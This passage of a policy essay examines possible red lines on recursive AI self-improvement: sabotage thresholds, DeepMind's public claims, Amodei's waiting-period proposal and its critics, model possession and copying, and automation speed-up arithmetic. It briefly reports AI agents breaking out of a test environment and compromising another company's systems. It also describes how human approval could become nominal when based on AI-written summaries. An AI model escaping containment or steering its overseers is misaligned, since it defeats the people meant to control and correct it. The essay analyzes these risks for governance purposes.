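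Their general rule, however, is that a state can expect an attack on its project if "any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk", and they do not say that sabotage should begin when a recursion begins. The trigger is therefore the rival's judgment, which the state that has to stay below the line cannot see. American officials gave Iran a similar warning in 2021 when they objected to advances that came "too close for comfort". Two rivals might also judge the same project differently, and it would be safe from attack only if the more nervous one found the risk acceptable.

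Hendrycks and colleagues recognize the difficulty, listing "define escalation thresholds" among the problems that have no clean technical solution and need continual attention. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that a standoff based on sabotage stays stable only if states can see a great deal of each other's projects, and that it is hard to predict whether they will. It concludes that visibility is probably high as long as advanced training needs many thousands of chips, but that this could change. With a vague trigger and poor visibility, a government would have to guess both what its rival was doing and whether that was enough to justify an attack.

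*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states make the standoff clearer over time by telling each other which actions would bring which response, and by using the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. An AI inspector could protect a site's secrets by examining its code and commands and reporting only whether the site was creating "new destabilizing models". This could spare data centers that only run chatbots from sabotage. But the two governments would first have to agree on a definition of "destabilizing" for the inspector to use.

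A defender could also argue that some vagueness is useful. Obama's officials refused to draw a precise line for Iran in 2012 because Iran would then have known how far it could go. That argument is weaker for AI if rivals fear falling behind. A government unsure of the limit may be more cautious, or it may hide its research and hurry to finish before anyone objects.

### Google DeepMind and the meaning of self-improvement

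It can be hard to tell how close a laboratory is to a red line on self-improvement, even when its chief discusses the subject in public. On 29 November 2026, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs on its own and said people would keep overseeing it. AI agents already control part of the computing resources used to develop the next versions of Gemini, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026).

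In these reports, "recursive self-improvement" covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug new models. Hendrycks and colleagues would call that AI-assisted research rather than recursion.

Measuring the pace of progress might not settle the matter, because the pace can hold steady even when AI contributes a lot. Suppose a laboratory's capability index rose by 10 points a year when people did all the research. The easy discoveries then run out, and people alone would manage only 6 points. If AI supplies the other 4, the index still rises by 10. The laboratory can truthfully report both that progress has not sped up and that AI is a major factor in it.

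Whether Google DeepMind had crossed a line therefore depends on how the line is worded. It had not crossed the Beijing line if its staff still approved and assisted the work. Its own 2025 threshold requires progress to accelerate substantially. More frequent releases are weak evidence of that, because a company can release models more often without improving them faster. A line based on AI doing a large share of the research would require someone to measure that share. Outsiders also depend on the company for most of this information. A foreign government that read only the headlines might have thought recursive self-improvement was under way.

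A test of research skill might give a regulator a firmer line. Suppose testers gave AI models and human experts the same research problems and measured how much compute each used on experiments before solving them. Parity with the experts would probably stand out most on this scale, but models could pass it quickly. To use invented figures, if the models' efficiency doubled every six months and the latest model was four times as efficient as the best expert, models would have reached parity a year earlier, and there would be little reason to draw the line at four times rather than five. The test would also cover only part of the work, since saving compute on experiments speeds up a laboratory only to the extent that experiments limit its progress.

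### A wait before a model helps build the next

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a line that does not require measuring how much of the research AI does. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued in September that companies should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements, including a speed limit to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement.

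Amodei describes self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used AI to write data-filtering code and make their chips' calculations more efficient. At the other, models would build their successors, which would build their own, without human intervention or understanding. He thinks AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon, and that it would be dangerous for any company to try. He wants a principled line between the two ends, and proposes a waiting period of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially". During that time, a company could not use a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of future ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

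The trigger is therefore the act of using a new model for a certain kind of research before the waiting period ends. During that period, the company can own and test the model, and the wait itself does not forbid selling access to customers. Similarly, Japan may hold plutonium under inspection as long as it does not use it for a weapon. The wait also gives inspectors and the company's staff a known period in which to examine the model.

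Anthropic adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to improve future models' capabilities. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had also held back a training run.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomed the idea of a waiting period but thought the proposed one too short. The estimates below are medians from the AI Futures Project's model of how fast AI might automate research, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain.

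| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 day wait for every new model | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

In the same model, delaying one pretraining run by six weeks while other research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

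Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, is much harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes that people would lose control six generations after self-improvement takes off, so six waits of 14 days would gain 84 days. He calls even this generous because it assumes no progress during the waits, when in practice a company could continue its research with the previous model. He also objects that Amodei would adopt the longer wait only if competitors did too, and argues that a company on course to cause a catastrophe should accept any delay unconditionally.

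Lifland and Häggström both want much more than a wait. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take years of slowdown, longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research while governments tried to negotiate one. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would get ahead. The United States could impose a wait of two or three months on its own companies without giving up the lead, but by Lifland's estimate that would gain little time.

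The wording also leaves gaps. Lifland's estimate generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement, but Amodei's version covers only a model with significantly greater capabilities. A company could release a series of slightly better models to its own researchers, each too similar to the last to trigger the wait. Regulators could prevent this salami slicing by comparing each model with the last one that had completed a wait. Anthropic's 14 days begin after training, and its promise doesn't specify whether researchers may use an unfinished version before then. Research "aimed at" improving capabilities is also hard to separate from safety research, since a better method for finding errors in a model's reasoning could serve both.

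A regulator could check compliance more easily than it could judge whether AI was improving itself. Companies can record which model each employee or agent uses and for what. Amodei wants outside evaluators inside the companies with roughly the access employees have, and they could inspect those records. Lifland would rather limit how much computing power a company may use for AI research, which inspectors could check without knowing which model did the work. Like limits on training compute, this limit would have to fall as methods became more efficient.

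### What possession would mean

A red line at possession, the nuclear line that comes latest in a weapon's development, is harder to apply to AI. With nuclear weapons, it was unclear whether a state possessed a bomb if it kept the device in parts, a few hours or days from assembly. An AI model has no such stage, because training produces a file of numbers and the model is usable as soon as that file exists. Safety work and product design may follow, but a government or company that wanted to use the model for research immediately could skip both.

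The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, and at one byte each, a file of that size would take about nine minutes to send over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. The owner could then run as many copies as its chips allowed. The workforce of a million automated researchers that Hendrycks and colleagues imagine could therefore start work on the day the first one was finished.

A rival that waited for proof of possession might therefore have no warning time. It would also have trouble finding a target. Israel and the United States do not know for certain where Iran's enriched uranium is, but any given quantity of it can be in only one place. Anyone who destroyed a data center to eliminate a model would have to be sure that nobody had copied the model elsewhere. The proposal by Chinese and Western scientists to shut down "all copies" has the same problem, unless the developer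 kept a complete record of the copies.

Unlike a bomb, an AI system able to do AI research could help build its successor and so shorten the time to the next threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues think a lead gained this way might last for years or become permanent, so a government that shared this view would want to act before the first such system existed.

The need for chips limits how quickly possession of a model becomes dangerous. A model can't run without them, and running thousands of copies takes large data centers, which satellites can find. A government that missed the end of a rival's training could still cut the power to those data centers while the copies were running. It would have to know which sites were running them and be prepared to shut down many ordinary services that used the same chips.

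### The case that progress is gradual

All of this matters less if AI takes over research gradually, rather than all at once. AI would first write code, then run experiments, then choose them, and people could watch the effects and respond at each stage. A study of more than 700 software firms gives some support to this view. AI coding agents greatly increased the amount of code developers wrote, but the firms did not release more software, according to Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026). One likely reason is that people still had to review the code.

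A standard formula shows why this can happen. If AI does a share *s* of the work *k* times faster and people do the rest at their old speed, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ k)

With AI that works 100 times as fast as a person, the figure in the example from *Superintelligence Strategy*, the result is:

| Share of research that AI does | Overall speed-up | Time for a year's progress |
|---|---|---|
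| 50 percent | 2.0 times | 6 months |
| 80 percent | 4.8 times | 2.5 months |
| 90 percent | 9.2 times | 6 weeks |
| 99 percent | 50 times | 1 week |
| 100 percent | 100 times | Under 4 days |

The upper rows support the gradual view. Even after AI has taken over half the work, progress is only twice as fast, and outsiders would have time to notice. Some of the remaining work may remain hard to automate for a long time. For example, experiments take time to run on a limited number of chips, however well designed they are. If this waiting makes up a tenth of the work, the total speed-up stays below tenfold.

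The lower rows show the weakness in relying on it. Moving from 90 to 99 percent speeds up the work by a much larger factor than reaching 50 percent did, and removing people entirely doubles the speed again. The firms in the software study were slow because people still reviewed the code, so the study is weak evidence about a laboratory that stopped reviewing it. Progress could be gradual for years and then leave a government a few weeks to respond to the final stage. A tenfold speed-up alone would reduce two years of warning to about ten weeks, which is less than many governments would need to detect the change, reach a decision and act.

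People who expect gradual progress could still draw an autonomy line, but they would worry less about drawing it a little too late. People who expect a sudden acceleration need to draw it well before full automation, where the signs are least clear.

### Closer to the danger and harder to see

An autonomy line corresponds to the danger more closely than a compute line does. An AI that can do research alone would cross it even if better methods let a small training run produce that AI, while a very large run that produces an ordinary chatbot would not. The line also doesn't depend on predicting which weapon or cyberattack an AI might make possible, because it concerns whether people can still stop the process.

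Full automation is fairly salient as well, because a laboratory where no person takes part in the research is different in kind from one with a few people left. A rise from 87 to 88 percent on some measure of automation makes little difference. But almost everyone who wants a line wants it drawn before full automation, and they have not agreed on a marker. The Beijing scientists chose human approval and assistance, OpenAI chose the pace of progress or the skill of an agent, and Amodei chose a date.

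Self-replication is easier to define than self-improvement. If an AI puts a working copy of itself on a computer outside its developer's control, investigators who find the copy can establish that it happened. Developers have already had trouble containing AI agents. In August 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and compromised another company's systems. The agents did not need to copy or improve themselves to do this, so a line limited to replication would not have covered the incident.

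AI self-improvement happens inside a laboratory, on the same chips and in the same buildings as human-directed research, so satellite images cannot show whether an employee or an AI agent designed an experiment. The useful evidence is in the laboratory's records and in what its staff know. To get it, a foreign government would need permission or an informant like the one the United States had in Taiwan.

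Even an evaluator with full access might struggle to tell whether people were still in control. An employee could approve every new model, as the Beijing statement requires, after reading a summary written by the AI that built the model. The company would then have a record of human approval at each step, although nobody there understood what they had approved.
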